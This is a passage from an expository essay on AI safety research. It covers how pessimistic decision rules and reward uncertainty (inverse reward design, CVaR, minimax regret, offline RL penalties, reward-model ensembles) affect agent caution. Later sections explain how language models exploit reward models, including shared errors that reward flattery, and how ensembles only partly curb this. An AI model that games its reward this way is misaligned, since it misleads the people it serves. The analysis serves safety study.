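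In two harder conditions, the terrain type was hidden. Each cell produced 50 numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution that depended on its terrain type, and the designer had no label for lava. She wanted to assign rewards of +1 to a target, +0.1 to dirt and −0.2 to grass. In one condition, she fitted a linear reward function to 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains. In the other, she built a classifier that sorted cells into the three familiar types and assigned rewards based on its output.

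In the simple conditions, robots using inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, and the linear version gave much the same result. The classifier version was far harder for every method. The literal robot did worse because the classifier had a fair chance of mislabeling at least one lava cell as a target. Inverse reward design also did worse, because it reasoned about the classifier's output, which made it harder to work out how uncertain to be about the original 50 numbers.

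The main experiment varied whether the robot took the proxy reward literally and how it approximated the posterior. Every robot that had the posterior also planned for the worst case, so the results can't show whether the posterior or the worst-case planning kept it out of the lava. The researchers left out a robot that averages over the possible rewards because, as their appendix notes, it would ignore the uncertainty.

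In the simple lava condition, no training route crosses lava, so the weight on lava does not affect the likelihood. If the prior treats that weight separately from the others and centres it on zero, the posterior does too. The mean value of lava is then zero, and the averaging robot crosses it whenever that shortens the trip. In the sensor condition, if half the weight of evidence indicates that a cell is a target, the cell keeps about half of a target's value, which may be enough to attract a nearby robot. By this rough reckoning, the sceptics are right about Lavaland, at least in that the posterior would not have protected the robot without the worst-case rule.

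However, the worst-case rule would have been useless without the posterior. A robot that took the worst case over everything its prior allowed would have to assume that grass, dirt and even the target might be terrible, so it would have no reason to go anywhere. The posterior limits the pessimism to things the designer never considered. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this the right kind of uncertainty, and it lets their robot avoid lava and still reach the target.

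Their robot also avoids good surprises. It treats a pot of gold the designer never mentioned the same way it treats lava, because some candidate rewards in its sample will give the gold a bad score. The researchers expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to making better use of the posterior. This would bring back the value of information, which their planner leaves out.

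Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, built a system along these lines. A person chooses which of several reward functions works best in each of a batch of environments, and the system updates its posterior from those choices, using a risk-averse planner while it learns. His evaluation includes a planner that averages over the same posterior, the comparison missing from Lavaland. But one of his main measures is how much the risk-averse planner reduces the variance of the rewards along its route, and a planner built to avoid variance should do well on that measure whether or not it avoids harm.

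### Degrees of pessimism

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) lets the designer choose anything between the average and the worst case. The robot computes a plan's expected reward under each candidate reward function, ranks the candidates from worst to best for that plan, and averages over the worst fraction *α* of the probability. At *α* = 1 this is ordinary averaging, and for small enough *α* it is the worst case.

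For the shortcut, the worst tenth of the probability gives −50 and the rest gives +10. When *α* is at least 0.1, its CVaR is

$$\frac{0.1 \times (-50) + (\alpha - 0.1) \times 10}{\alpha} = 10 - \frac{6}{\alpha}.$$

This is below the detour's 3 whenever *α* is less than 6/7. The robot therefore takes the detour if it leaves out slightly more than the best seventh of cases, which doesn't require extreme pessimism. With a smaller *p* it would have to be more pessimistic. At *p* = 0.01, it takes the detour only if *α* is below about 0.086.

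The formula can also be written as 10 − 60 × (0.1/*α*), which is the score a risk-neutral robot would give the shortcut if it put the probability of harm at 0.1/*α*. For this plan, CVaR therefore has the same effect as a higher prior probability of harm. The two have opposite effects on a plan to spend the morning fencing off the patch, which is wasted effort if the owner has no use for the plants. A higher probability of harm makes the fence more attractive, while CVaR makes it less attractive because it gives more weight to the case where the effort is wasted.

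Some planners instead subtract a multiple of the variance, which Liampas offers as an option. This can make a robot reject a route that is better under every possible reward. For example, a route might be worth 4 if the owner has no use for the plants and 64 if she values them, again with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Both values exceed the detour's 3. But the route's mean is 10 and its variance is 324, so a robot that subtracts 0.03 times the variance scores it at 0.28 and takes the detour. The worst-case rule and CVaR avoid this mistake because they penalize only bad outcomes.

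### The reference point

Adding a constant to a reward function never changes which plan is best under it, so the owner's behaviour can't reveal the constant. A robot that infers her reward function has to choose one, and it may choose a different constant for each candidate function. These choices don't affect which plan has the highest average reward, because they shift every plan's average by the same amount, but they can change which plan has the best worst case.

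In the table below, the upper two rows measure each plan against the detour, and the lower two measure each plan against the shortcut. The gap between the two plans in each column is the same with either reference.

| Reference point | Plan | Owner does not value the plants | Owner values the plants | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | Shortcut | +7 | −53 | −53 |
| Detour | Detour | 0 | 0 | 0 |
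| Shortcut | Shortcut | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut | Detour | −7 | +53 | −7 |

A worst-case planner chooses the detour if rewards are measured relative to the detour, but if they are measured relative to the shortcut, it drives the robot over the plants to avoid a possible loss of 7. CVaR has the same problem, and a planner that uses it chooses the shortcut at every value of *α* when the shortcut is the reference point.

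A worst-case planner sticks with its reference plan unless some alternative is better under every candidate reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note this and call it clearly undesirable when the zero point is arbitrary. Much of the planner's caution therefore comes from the choice of reference. If a robot's usual route crosses the patch and the designer measures rewards against that route, pessimism gives the robot a reason to keep taking it, even though doing so destroys plants.

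The researchers compared three reference points before running the main experiment:

- The value of the starting position, which keeps the robot where it is when it is very unsure.
- The average features of its routes in training, which draws it back to the kind of behaviour its designer expected.
- A quantity that summarizes how much reward is available across all possible routes under each candidate.

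The training average worked best. The researchers put this down to the similarity between their training and test maps, since even with lava about, the robot could usually find a route much like the ones it took in training. They expected the right choice to depend on the situation. The training average is also the reference that comes closest to plain conservatism, because it favours familiar behaviour. (Impact penalties need a reference point too, for much the same reason.)

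### Minimax regret

Minimax regret is unaffected by arbitrary constants added to the candidate rewards. Under each candidate, a plan's regret is the difference between the best reward any available plan could achieve and the reward this plan achieves. The robot chooses the plan whose largest regret across the candidates is smallest. Adding a constant to a candidate raises every plan's reward by the same amount, so the regrets stay the same.

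The shortcut has a regret of 53 if the owner values the plants, and the detour has a regret of 7 if she doesn't. Each plan has zero regret in the other case, so the robot compares 53 with 7 and takes the detour, however the table is written.

One drawback of the rule is that regret depends on which plans are available, including ones the robot will reject. Suppose the robot could also flatten the whole patch to make a permanent road, which is worth +60 if the owner has no use for the plants and −100 if she values them. The road's largest regret is 103, so the robot won't build it. But adding the road as an option raises the detour's largest regret to 57, because the detour gives up the road, while the shortcut's stays at 53. The robot therefore switches from the detour to the shortcut and goes over the plants.

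Regret also includes missed opportunities, so minimizing it doesn't automatically favour the familiar as the worst-case rule does. If a strange cell could be worth −50 or +50 and walking past it is worth 0, entering and walking past both have a largest regret of 50. A minimax-regret robot is indifferent between them, whereas a worst-case robot that measures rewards against walking past stays out. The minimax-regret robot could therefore find a pot of gold that the worst-case robot would miss, but it could also walk into lava.

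Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not test minimax regret, but their summary of available reward is closely related. It is a soft maximum, a smooth quantity that depends mostly on the best routes, so subtracting it compares each route with roughly the best the robot could have done. Subtracting it also cancels the constants. In their comparison, it did less well than the training average.

### One worst case per route or one per step

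A worst-case planner also has to decide how often the worst case may change. In the formula above, a single candidate judges the entire route. The alternative is to take the minimum separately at each step:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi} \sum_{s \in \xi} \min_{i}\; w_i^\top \phi(s).$$

Suppose the robot knows that the owner loves either the roses or the lavender but doesn't know which, and that destroying the bed she loves is a loss of 50. A route that crosses both beds loses 50 under either candidate reward. A per-step planner counts a loss of 50 at the roses and another 50 at the lavender, for a total of 100. It would therefore choose a certain loss of 60 elsewhere, which is worse whichever flowers she loves.

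Even so, the per-step version avoided lava and deceptive cells substantially better, and this choice made more difference than any other the researchers tried. They think this is because the robot has only a sample from its posterior. When one reward function is used to evaluate the whole route, the sample must include one that penalizes every kind of strange cell. If each draw has an independent 50% chance of penalizing any given kind, only one draw in sixteen penalizes all four kinds. Per-step planning needs only one draw that penalizes each kind, and these can be different draws.

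The more successful planner ignored which values came from the same candidate reward and used only the worst value for each type of ground. This gives some support to the view that plain conservatism explains the caution, though the planner still needed the posterior to identify familiar ground.

### Learning to be cautious

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) varied an agent's pessimism while holding its belief about rewards fixed. The agent receives rewards during training and then faces unfamiliar situations without further feedback. It can't expect to learn more, so the value of information doesn't affect its behavior.

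The belief consists of 2,000 neural networks, each of which learns to predict rewards from the same experience. They start from different random weights and see the examples in different orders. The networks agree about familiar inputs and tend to disagree about strange ones, so together they stand in for a posterior over rewards. (Some developers of language models use ensembles of reward models in a similar way.)

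The agent plans with a method called *k*-of-*N*. In each round, it draws *N* reward functions from the belief, finds the *k* under which its current policy scores lowest, and adjusts the policy to do better on their average. If *k* equals *N*, this amounts to risk-neutral planning. As *N* grows, the method approaches CVaR with *α* = *k*/*N*. In the shortcut example, even 1-of-2 is enough to make the agent take the detour. The probability that at least one of two draws makes the shortcut harmful is 0.19, so the shortcut scores 10 − 60 × 0.19 = −1.4.

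In the main image task, the agent sees a handwritten digit and earns 1 for choosing the matching label and 0 for a wrong one. An eleventh action, which the researchers call asking for help, always earns 0.25. After training, they show the agent pictures of clothing or letters. No digit label is correct for these, so the sensible choice is the sure 0.25. A baseline that maximizes the reward predicted by a single network asked for help on about 2% of clothing images and 1% of letters. The 1-of-20 agent asked for help on 89% and 68%.

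Those figures come from agents that planned for one image at a time. When a single draw of reward functions had to cover all the clothing images together, the 1-of-20 agent's rate fell to 29%, and on letters the robust agents reached only 3% to 6%. The gap resembles the one in Lavaland, in that pessimism has more effect when the agent can pick a new worst case for each situation.

The baseline differs from the 1-of-20 agent in its belief as well as its rule. Comparing the *k*-of-*N* agents with one another removes that difference, and on unfamiliar images they chose the help action more often as *k*/*N* fell. They also paid for their caution on familiar digits, planning for one image at a time:

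| Result on familiar digits | 1-of-20 | 1-of-10 | 5-of-10 | 10-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the help action | 2.83% | 1.72% | 0.41% | 0.02% |
| Chose the correct label | 96.87% | 97.95% | 99.07% | 99.39% |

The eleventh action is called "asking for help", but the agent gets no help and never finds out what the picture showed. Like the detour, the action gives a safe reward. When the researchers raised that reward to 0.5, agents took the action almost every time, and when they cut it to 0.1, cautious agents took it less often. The task therefore shows that a pessimistic agent prefers a safe option, but not that pessimism makes an agent seek an answer.

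Other versions removed the obvious safe choice. In one, a correct label *a* earns *a* + 1 and an incorrect one loses (*a* + 2)/9, so wrong labels lose less when the digit is low. The pessimistic agents shifted towards low digits on clothing images, though no one had told them which actions were safe. A further version added a help action worth 1/20 when a signal was on and −11/9 when it was off. The pessimistic agents used it only when the signal was on. But pessimism reduced accuracy on familiar digits more in this version. The 1-of-20 agent labelled only 84% of them correctly, compared with 99% for the 10-of-10 agent.

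The driving task is the clearest test of the decision rule. A car moves along a two-lane road on a small grid at a speed from 0 to 3. It earns 1 for each space forward, loses 2 for each space off the road, and loses twice its speed for hitting an obstacle. Obstacles appear only beside the road in training, but also on it in the test. The researchers ran six agents, from 1-of-20 to 20-of-20, with the same belief.

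The more pessimistic agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, at lower speeds. The least pessimistic ones drove at full speed almost all the time, as they had in training. The 20-of-20 agent had a full distribution over reward functions, including some that penalized obstacles on the road, but it drove as if it had no such uncertainty. Mohammedalamen and colleagues explained in their 2021 preprint of the paper that the average reward function reflected the clear evidence that driving fast is rewarded. This experimental example of the collapse to the mean reward is strong evidence that, for an agent with nothing more to learn, uncertainty about rewards need not produce caution unless the agent applies a pessimistic rule to it.

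### Pessimism needs something to be pessimistic about

The supporters' best reply is in a footnote to the same preprint, which warns against equating caution with robustness to uncertainty, because whether a robust policy is cautious depends critically on the agent's belief. The pessimistic drivers slowed down because some of the networks had generalized from obstacles beside the road to obstacles on it. If every network had treated obstacles on the road as harmless, 1-of-20 would have driven as fast as 20-of-20. In general, a worst-case rule can't protect against a harm that none of its candidate rewards penalizes.

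The image task shows this too. The 1-of-20 agent often failed to choose the safe payment for letters such as o, s and z, which look like 0, 5 and 2. The networks probably gave the same predictions for these letters, and when the candidate rewards are the same, the worst case equals the average.

The researchers also varied the amount of training data, after adding some noise to the rewards. With 1% of the digits, making the agent more pessimistic did not make it choose the help action more often, because the networks had not yet learned that this action gives a small but steady reward. With 10% of the digits, pessimism again made the agent more cautious, and the link was even stronger than with the full set. Pessimism therefore leads to caution only if the agent has also learned which actions are safe.

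None of this restores the argument from learning, because the agent in these experiments never expects to find out which candidate reward is right. With the agent's belief held fixed, changing the decision rule was enough to make its careless driving careful.

### Rewards that nobody ever reveals

An agent may also face rewards that it will never observe. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) studies this with a robot that waters plants. The robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant and loses 1 for watering a wet one, but it sees these rewards only when somebody is monitoring it.

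Problems differ in what the agent could ever know about the reward. A problem is solvable if some policy is best under every reward function that fits what the agent can observe, and unsolvable if no policy is. In a hopeless problem, any policy could be the best one, as happens when the agent never sees a reward. Neither waiting for information nor keeping its options open helps the agent in a hopeless problem, so any caution has to come from its prior or its decision rule.

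The robot can still generalize. When the researchers monitored only the left half of a room, it learned to water the plants on the right equally well, although the problem is formally unsolvable. They then put cacti in the unmonitored half, with a penalty of 1 for watering one. The robot had never seen that penalty, and it watered the cacti about as often as the other plants.

To curb this, the researchers trained 500 reward models and applied the *k*-of-*N* method. They let the robot learn about ordinary plants and cacti in the monitored half and added unfamiliar plants to the unmonitored half. A robot with a single reward model watered one of the unfamiliar types about 4 times per episode, though this varied greatly between runs. The 5-of-10 and 1-of-10 robots watered it about a fifth as often, but watered the ordinary plants in the unmonitored half about 16% more often than the single-model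 robot did.

These results are weaker evidence for pessimism than those from the driving task. The comparison robot had one reward model rather than an average of 500, so some of the improvement may come from averaging out individual models' errors. The two pessimistic robots behaved almost identically towards that plant. They also watered ordinary plants in the monitored half about 30% more often than the single-model robot, which pessimism about unfamiliar rewards does not obviously explain. A 10-of-10 robot would help separate the effects of pessimism and averaging.

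The garden example also makes leaving an unfamiliar plant alone the safe option. The robot loses a point for watering the wrong plant but nothing for letting one dry out, so doing nothing always scores zero. If an unfamiliar plant would die without water and its owner would mind, some of the possible rewards would penalize inaction, and a pessimistic robot might water the plant.

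## Pessimistic offline learning and learned reward models

Offline reinforcement learning studies agents that have to learn a policy from a fixed dataset. Unlike the gardening robot, which had to guess at rewards it was never shown, such an agent may have plenty of recorded rewards, but it can't collect more before it acts. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, give health records and logs of human driving as examples, since experiments on patients or in traffic are costly and risky.

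*Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) notes that pessimism is the most common way to handle what offline data leave out. The field's standard set-up takes the recorded rewards as correct, so its results show what pessimism can achieve without uncertainty about whether those rewards measure the right thing.

### Why the best-looking action disappoints

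An agent can estimate an action's value by averaging the rewards recorded for it. With few records, the average may be far too high or far too low, and an agent that picks the action with the highest average tends to pick one whose average is too high. Jin and colleagues show this with a bandit problem, in which the agent chooses among several actions that give random rewards.

Suppose ten actions are all worth 0 on average, each reward carries noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the dataset contains one try of each action. The highest of the ten recorded rewards is about 1.54 on average, so an agent that picks that action expects about 1.54 and gets 0 on average. The error comes from selecting the highest reward, since each recorded reward is an unbiased estimate of its own action's value.

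When some actions have many more records than others, the agent tends to favor the rarely tried ones, because their averages are the most likely to be badly wrong. Longer tasks make this worse, since a dataset is less likely to cover every combination of situation and action.

Suppose the box-carrying robot now makes deliveries in many similar gardens, and one owner in six values the plants. The shortcut is then worth (5/6) × 10 − (1/6) × 50 = 0 on average, and the detour is still worth 3. If the dataset contains only four drives along the shortcut, there is a 48% chance that all four were in gardens whose owners don't value the plants. In that case, the mean recorded reward for the shortcut is 10, and a robot that relies on that mean will take the shortcut everywhere.

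### A penalty for scarce data

The pessimistic remedy is to subtract a penalty that shrinks as the records accumulate. If $\hat\mu(a)$ is the mean recorded reward of action $a$ and $n(a)$ is the number of records, the score is

$$\hat\mu(a) - \frac{c}{\sqrt{n(a)}}.$$

The square root appears because the typical error of an average shrinks at that rate, so four times as many records halve it. The designer chooses *c*. With *c* = 20 and 100 recorded drives along the detour, the scores are:

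| Route | Recorded drives | Mean reward | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 4 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Detour | 100 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Given the records, the shortcut could be worth anywhere from 0 to 20 and the detour from 1 to 5. The robot judges each route by its lowest possible value, so it takes the detour. This is pessimistic planning over a reward set that comes from the data.

One more harmless drive, though, would raise the shortcut's score to 1.06 and make it win. A penalty with *c* = 20 is too small to be safe when a single drive can yield anything from −50 to +10. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, gives a *c* of about 73 for rewards in that range at 95% confidence. The shortcut would then need 27 harmless drives to win.

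Jin and colleagues prove what a sufficiently large penalty achieves. Write Γ(*a*) for the penalty on an action, and suppose that every estimate lies within Γ(*a*) of the action's true value *μ*(*a*). Let *a*\* be the best action and $\hat a$ the one with the highest score. Then

$$\mu(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat\mu(\hat a) - \Gamma(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat\mu(a^*) - \Gamma(a^*) \;\ge\; \mu(a^*) - 2\,\Gamma(a^*).$$

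The outer steps hold because the estimates are within the penalty of the truth, and the middle one because $\hat a$ has the highest score. The agent therefore falls short of the best action by at most twice the penalty on that action. For a task with *H* steps, Jin and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the last step and subtracts a penalty at each one. With high probability, its shortfall is at most

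$$2 \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h, a_h)\big],$$

where the average runs over the situations *s* and actions *a* that the best policy, *π*\*, would produce.

The formula includes only the penalties along the best policy, so the guarantee depends on how well the data cover that policy. If the detour is the better route, the robot loses at most 4, no matter how rarely anyone has driven the shortcut, but if the shortcut is better, the guarantee allows a loss of up to 20. The robot can outperform the people who produced the data, even if most of their driving was bad, as long as the data include enough good driving. With adequate coverage, the bound falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recorded runs. Jin and colleagues also prove that in problems with a certain linear structure, no algorithm can improve on this guarantee by more than factors that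 depend on the size of the problem.

Pessimistic offline methods subtract a penalty for uncertainty from an action's score. In online reinforcement learning, where the agent can keep collecting data, designers add the same quantity as a bonus for exploring. One measure of uncertainty can therefore make an agent avoid unfamiliar actions or seek them out, depending on whether the designer subtracts or adds it.

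### Four hundred drives with the harm left out

The proof assumes that the recorded rewards come from the true reward function. Suppose instead that the log records only delivery times and covers 400 drives along the shortcut. Every drive was quick, so the mean is still 10. The penalty is now 20/√400 = 1, so the shortcut scores 9 against the detour's 1. The robot takes the shortcut, whose true value is 0, and the extra data has made it more confident in that choice.

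If the log had included the harm, the shortcut's mean over 400 drives would be close to 0. The penalty would lower its score to about −1, and the robot would take the detour. A risk-neutral robot would also take the detour, because the shortcut's mean of 0 is less than the detour's 3. With this much data, the penalty doesn't change the robot's choice, whether or not the log records the harm.

A larger penalty would not help. For any *c*, the shortcut scores 10 − *c*/20 and the detour scores 3 − *c*/10. The detour now has fewer records, so raising *c* lowers its score faster and widens the shortcut's lead.

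Scarce data and a wrongly measured objective are therefore different problems. More records of the same kind solve the first but make the second harder to notice. If the designer allows a margin of twice the penalty on each side, the reward set from the 400 drives puts the shortcut's value between 8 and 12, far from its true value of 0.

A robot that treated the log only as evidence about the true reward, as in inverse reward design, would estimate how likely these records are if the owners value their plants. The log has no column for plants, so it would look the same whether or not the owners value them, and the 400 drives leave the probability of harm at one in six. At that probability, even a robot that averages over the candidate rewards prefers the detour, by 3 to 0. In this case the plants are protected by uncertainty about the objective, not by pessimism about the amount of data.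 That protection still requires someone to have included harm to plants among the candidate rewards.

### Whether pessimism is the best rule for fixed data

Even when the records measure the right thing, pessimism has rivals. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, study a family of rules that score each action by

$$\hat\mu(a) + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n(a)}}.$$

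A negative *α* makes the robot pessimistic, a positive one makes it optimistic, and at zero the amount of data doesn't affect the scores. With the original four drives along the shortcut, the shortcut scores 0 and the detour 1 at *α* = −20, compared with 10 and 3 at *α* = 0 and 20 and 5 at *α* = 20, so only the pessimistic robot takes the detour.

Xiao and colleagues compare the rules by regret, measured in expected reward. They prove that every rule in the family has nearly the smallest possible worst-case regret if the adjustment isn't too large. Optimistic rules can fail by choosing a poorly tested bad action, and pessimistic rules by passing over a poorly tested good one. The least-tested action limits how well any rule can do in the worst case. They also prove that no rule comes close to the best achievable regret on every individual problem.

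Jin and colleagues' optimality result still holds because it uses a different measure, which judges the shortfall relative to how well the data cover the best policy. Xiao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by dividing regret by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value. By that measure, pessimism is nearly optimal, while optimism and plain averaging can do arbitrarily badly. So pessimism is the right choice for a designer who wants good results whenever the data contain good information about the best action, and who will accept poor results when they don't.

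Whether pessimism or optimism does better depends on how the data were collected. In simulations with 100 actions, pessimism did best when the data came from a policy that mostly chose the best or tenth-best action. Optimism did best when the good actions had rarely been tried and the rest had been tried often. Xiao and colleagues also compare regret bounds when the data cover a random selection of the actions well. Pessimism has the smaller bound at least half the time when one of two actions is well covered, and in at least 251 of 252 cases when five of ten are.

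Amodei and colleagues argue that random changes are more likely to be very bad than very good. That would be a further reason for pessimism, but it rests on a judgement about the world that does not follow from the theorems.

### Agents that keep learning after deployment

Unlike the agents discussed so far, which choose a policy once and keep it, the agent Ghosh and colleagues consider keeps observing after training and can change course. Many environments may fit the same dataset, so the agent assigns probabilities to them and maximizes its average reward, weighted by those probabilities. They prove that the best policy for such an agent generally depends on what it has observed since it started acting, and that the best fixed policy can do far worse.

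The paper's first example is a driver who has plenty of data about the main roads but little about a side street that may be quicker. A pessimistic driver stays on the main road, while an adaptive one tries the side street and turns back if it looks bad.

They tested the idea in a room with four doors, of which one is unlocked. A photograph tells the agent which door to use, but the agent may misread it. Ghosh and colleagues trained ensembles of models to estimate the value of each action and compared several ways of using them:

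- A pessimistic agent often failed when only some of the models were wrong, because their low estimates for the correct door counted too heavily against it.
- An agent that averaged the models did better, but its performance fell once most of them were wrong.
- An adaptive agent could often succeed when only one model was right, since it tried another door after finding one locked.

In a harder test with mazes, the adaptive agent solved 79% of unfamiliar mazes after training on 1,000 others, compared with 75% for both a pessimistic agent and one with no ensemble. That gap is about the size of the reported error margins. With only 200 training mazes, the adaptive agent solved 31%, the pessimistic agent 23% and the agent with no ensemble 24%. The gains were small on a standard set of simulated robot tasks, which Ghosh and colleagues attributed to datasets that seldom left several distinct possibilities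 open.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, test the decision rule more cleanly. Their agent makes 100 pulls, choosing between two levers each time. The dataset covers only the first lever, which pays out half the time. They trained an ensemble of reward models on this dataset, and the models disagreed roughly ten times as much over the second lever as over the first. They then varied the penalty for disagreement. With a large enough penalty, the agent always pulled the first lever, whatever the second was worth. With no penalty, it tried the second lever and settled on the better one. It lost a little reward this way when the second lever was worse, and gained much more when the second was better.

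The value of information makes the second lever worth trying. If its chance of paying out were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and one pull revealed it exactly, the agent could then choose the better lever and expect 0.625 per pull instead of 0.5. The same calculation gives the robot in the off-switch game a reason to wait for its human, but here it gives the agent a reason to try the unfamiliar action.

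That is a problem when the trial itself does the damage. Suppose the box-carrying robot has ten deliveries to make in ten identical gardens belonging to one owner, who never answers questions but complains at once if the robot destroys a patch she values. The probability that she values the plants is 0.3. For a single delivery, the shortcut is worth 10 − 60 × 0.3 = −8, so a risk-neutral robot takes the detour. Over ten deliveries, it can drive over the first patch and see whether she complains:

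| Plan for ten deliveries | Owner does not value the plants (probability 0.7) | Owner values the plants (probability 0.3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the detour every time | +30 | +30 | +30 |
| Drive over one patch, then adapt | +100 | −23 | +63.1 |

The robot destroys the first patch as an experiment, and would do so at any probability of harm below about 0.57. A worst-case robot compares −23 with 30 and always takes the detour. If the owner did answer questions, at a one-off penalty of 1, asking would be worth 78, more than either plan. Expecting to learn therefore makes the robot careful when it can ask, but can make it reckless when it can only learn by acting.

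Dropping pessimism also brings back the original problem of overestimating actions. Ni and colleagues address this by training the agent on long imagined sequences. Each sequence ends with a guess at the value of everything that follows, and overestimates come from this guess. If rewards lose 1% of their weight per step, the guess keeps 95% of its weight after 5 steps but only about 8% after 256. Their method usually imagines 64 to 512 steps and stops early where the models disagree too much. Across 33 datasets, it matched the leading conservative methods overall and achieved the best results yet on seven. On the realistic tasks, it did best where the data were of low quality, or of medium quality with moderate coverage.

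Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that training should preserve this flexibility whenever a policy will keep learning after deployment, as language models and robots now often do. Training that pushes an action's probability close to zero can make the action hard to recover later, even if it turns out to be good. They add that a policy can adapt and still be risk-averse. Such a robot could learn from any complaint it received without destroying a patch to provoke one.

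### Combining several reward models

RLHF raises the same problem for language models. The reward model, which learns from people's comparisons between replies, overrates some replies, and training tends to push the language model toward them. Researchers call this overoptimization.

A common defence is to train several reward models and combine their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine them: take the mean, take the lowest score, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. The table applies these rules to three imaginary replies.

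| Reply | Scores from three models | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.2 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Answer that exploits one model | 10, 3, 2 | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Answer that exploits all three | 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The mean ranks the second reply above the sound one because one model's very high score outweighs the others' lower scores. The 2023 paper therefore classes the mean as a non-conservative rule. Using the lowest score protects against a bad reply as long as at least one model does not overrate it. However, a single model that scores a good answer unreasonably low can block it, much as the mistaken models did in the locked room.

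Ensembles take a lot of memory and computation when each member is itself a large language model. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes that they add overhead even when the members share most of their parameters, and looks for a less demanding measure of uncertainty that works with a single reward model.

### What averaging does and what pessimism adds

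Averaging several reward models makes scores more accurate without making them pessimistic, so an ensemble with a penalty can beat a single model because of the averaging, the penalty, or both. A simple calculation shows how much each contributes. Suppose each reward model's score is the reply's true value plus two independent errors, one shared by all the models and one specific to that model, each with a variance of 1. A language model picks the highest-scoring of 100 equally good replies.

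With one reward model, the winner's score is too high by about 3.55 on average. Averaging ten models reduces the excess to 2.63, and averaging an unlimited number reduces it to 2.51, which comes from the error the models share. Ten models therefore remove about 88% of the overestimate that averaging can remove.

Pessimism doesn't help in this example. The models are equally unreliable about every reply, so a penalty that reflects their unreliability lowers every score by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. Taking the lowest of the ten scores is worse than averaging them, because the models' own errors contribute a variance of about 0.34 to the lowest score but only 0.1 to the mean. Pessimism starts to help when the models are much less reliable about some replies than others.

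Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, found such disagreement among ten reward models trained on the same data with the same settings. The ten gave widely different scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. To isolate the effect of a penalty for uncertainty, the researchers then trained 80 copies of GPT-2, a small language model, with the penalty and 80 without it. Both groups used the mean of the ten models' scores as their reward, so averaging can't explain any difference between them. A separate reward model stood in for the true reward.

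The policies trained with the penalty varied less in true reward between training runs. The same happened with two larger models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Mistral-7B, for which other language models supplied the scores and uncertainty estimates. In a toy problem with three actions, using the uncertainty reduced the chance of ending up worse than the starting policy from 39% to 0.15%.

Uneven reliability also mattered in further simulations. When the variance of the reward estimates ranged from 3 to 100, ignoring these differences made the variance of the results about 16 times as large. When the range was only 3 to 10, ignoring them made it about 1.5 times as large.

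A stronger overall penalty for straying from the original model's behaviour could also explain the language-model results. Ordinary training already includes such a penalty, and Banerjee and colleagues' method multiplies it by the variance of the reward for each reply. In the tests with the larger models, the scoring model gave an interval on a scale from 1 to 100. An interval 20 points wide implies a variance of about 33, which on their printed algorithm makes the penalty 33 times as strong as in ordinary training. Policies that all stay close to the same starting point will resemble one another. A comparison group with a uniformly stronger penalty would show whether it matters which replies are penalised most or only how large the penalty is.

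Their theorem is better evidence that it matters where the penalty falls. If the errors are independent and average zero, a policy that allows for variance is no more likely than an ordinary one to end up worse than the starting policy. In that simplified model, an ordinary policy could not lower its risk just by staying closer to the starting policy, because even a short step in the wrong direction makes it worse.

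The experiment had no group trained on a single reward model, so it doesn't show how much averaging had already achieved. It also didn't test the worst-case rule. For agents in general, the *k*-of-*N* driving experiments remain better evidence that pessimism can change behaviour when the belief stays fixed.

*A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) applies pessimism to a different weakness of preference data, that people compare some options far more often than others. Suppose one path has won all 3 of its comparisons and another has won 60 out of 80, or 75%. If an agent starts out treating every win rate as equally likely, its average estimates are 80% for the first path and about 74% for the second, so an agent that goes by the average prefers the barely tested path. A pessimistic agent that averages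 only the lowest tenth of its probability distribution for each win rate gets about 45% and 66%, so it picks the well-tested path.

Xu and colleagues' method uses a prior of this kind and then plans with conditional value at risk. In their illustration, it chooses a longer but more reliable path. The method beat competing methods in maze and robot-control tasks, especially in the worst cases. But it changes both the estimates and the decision rule, so its advantage over a risk-neutral competitor can't be attributed to pessimism alone.

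### Errors that every model shares

In the table of replies, all three rules choose the answer that exploits every model. Every model gives it the same score, so the lowest score equals the mean and there is no variance to subtract. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found this weakness in practice. Ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the reward models made similar errors.

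Models that learn from the same comparisons are likely to have the same faults. If the people making the comparisons tend to prefer flattering answers, every model in the ensemble can learn to reward flattery. Collecting more comparisons from the same people would then make the models agree more closely, just as 400 quick deliveries made the shortcut look safe. A pessimistic rule could help only if some candidate reward function penalized flattery, and these comparisons would not produce one.

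Banerjee and colleagues rule this case out in their theory by assuming that each score's error is independent and averages zero. Their tests with the larger models also exclude it, because they define the true reward as the midpoint of the scoring model's interval. A flattering reply that the scoring model overrates would therefore count as truly good.

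## Quantilization and limits on optimization

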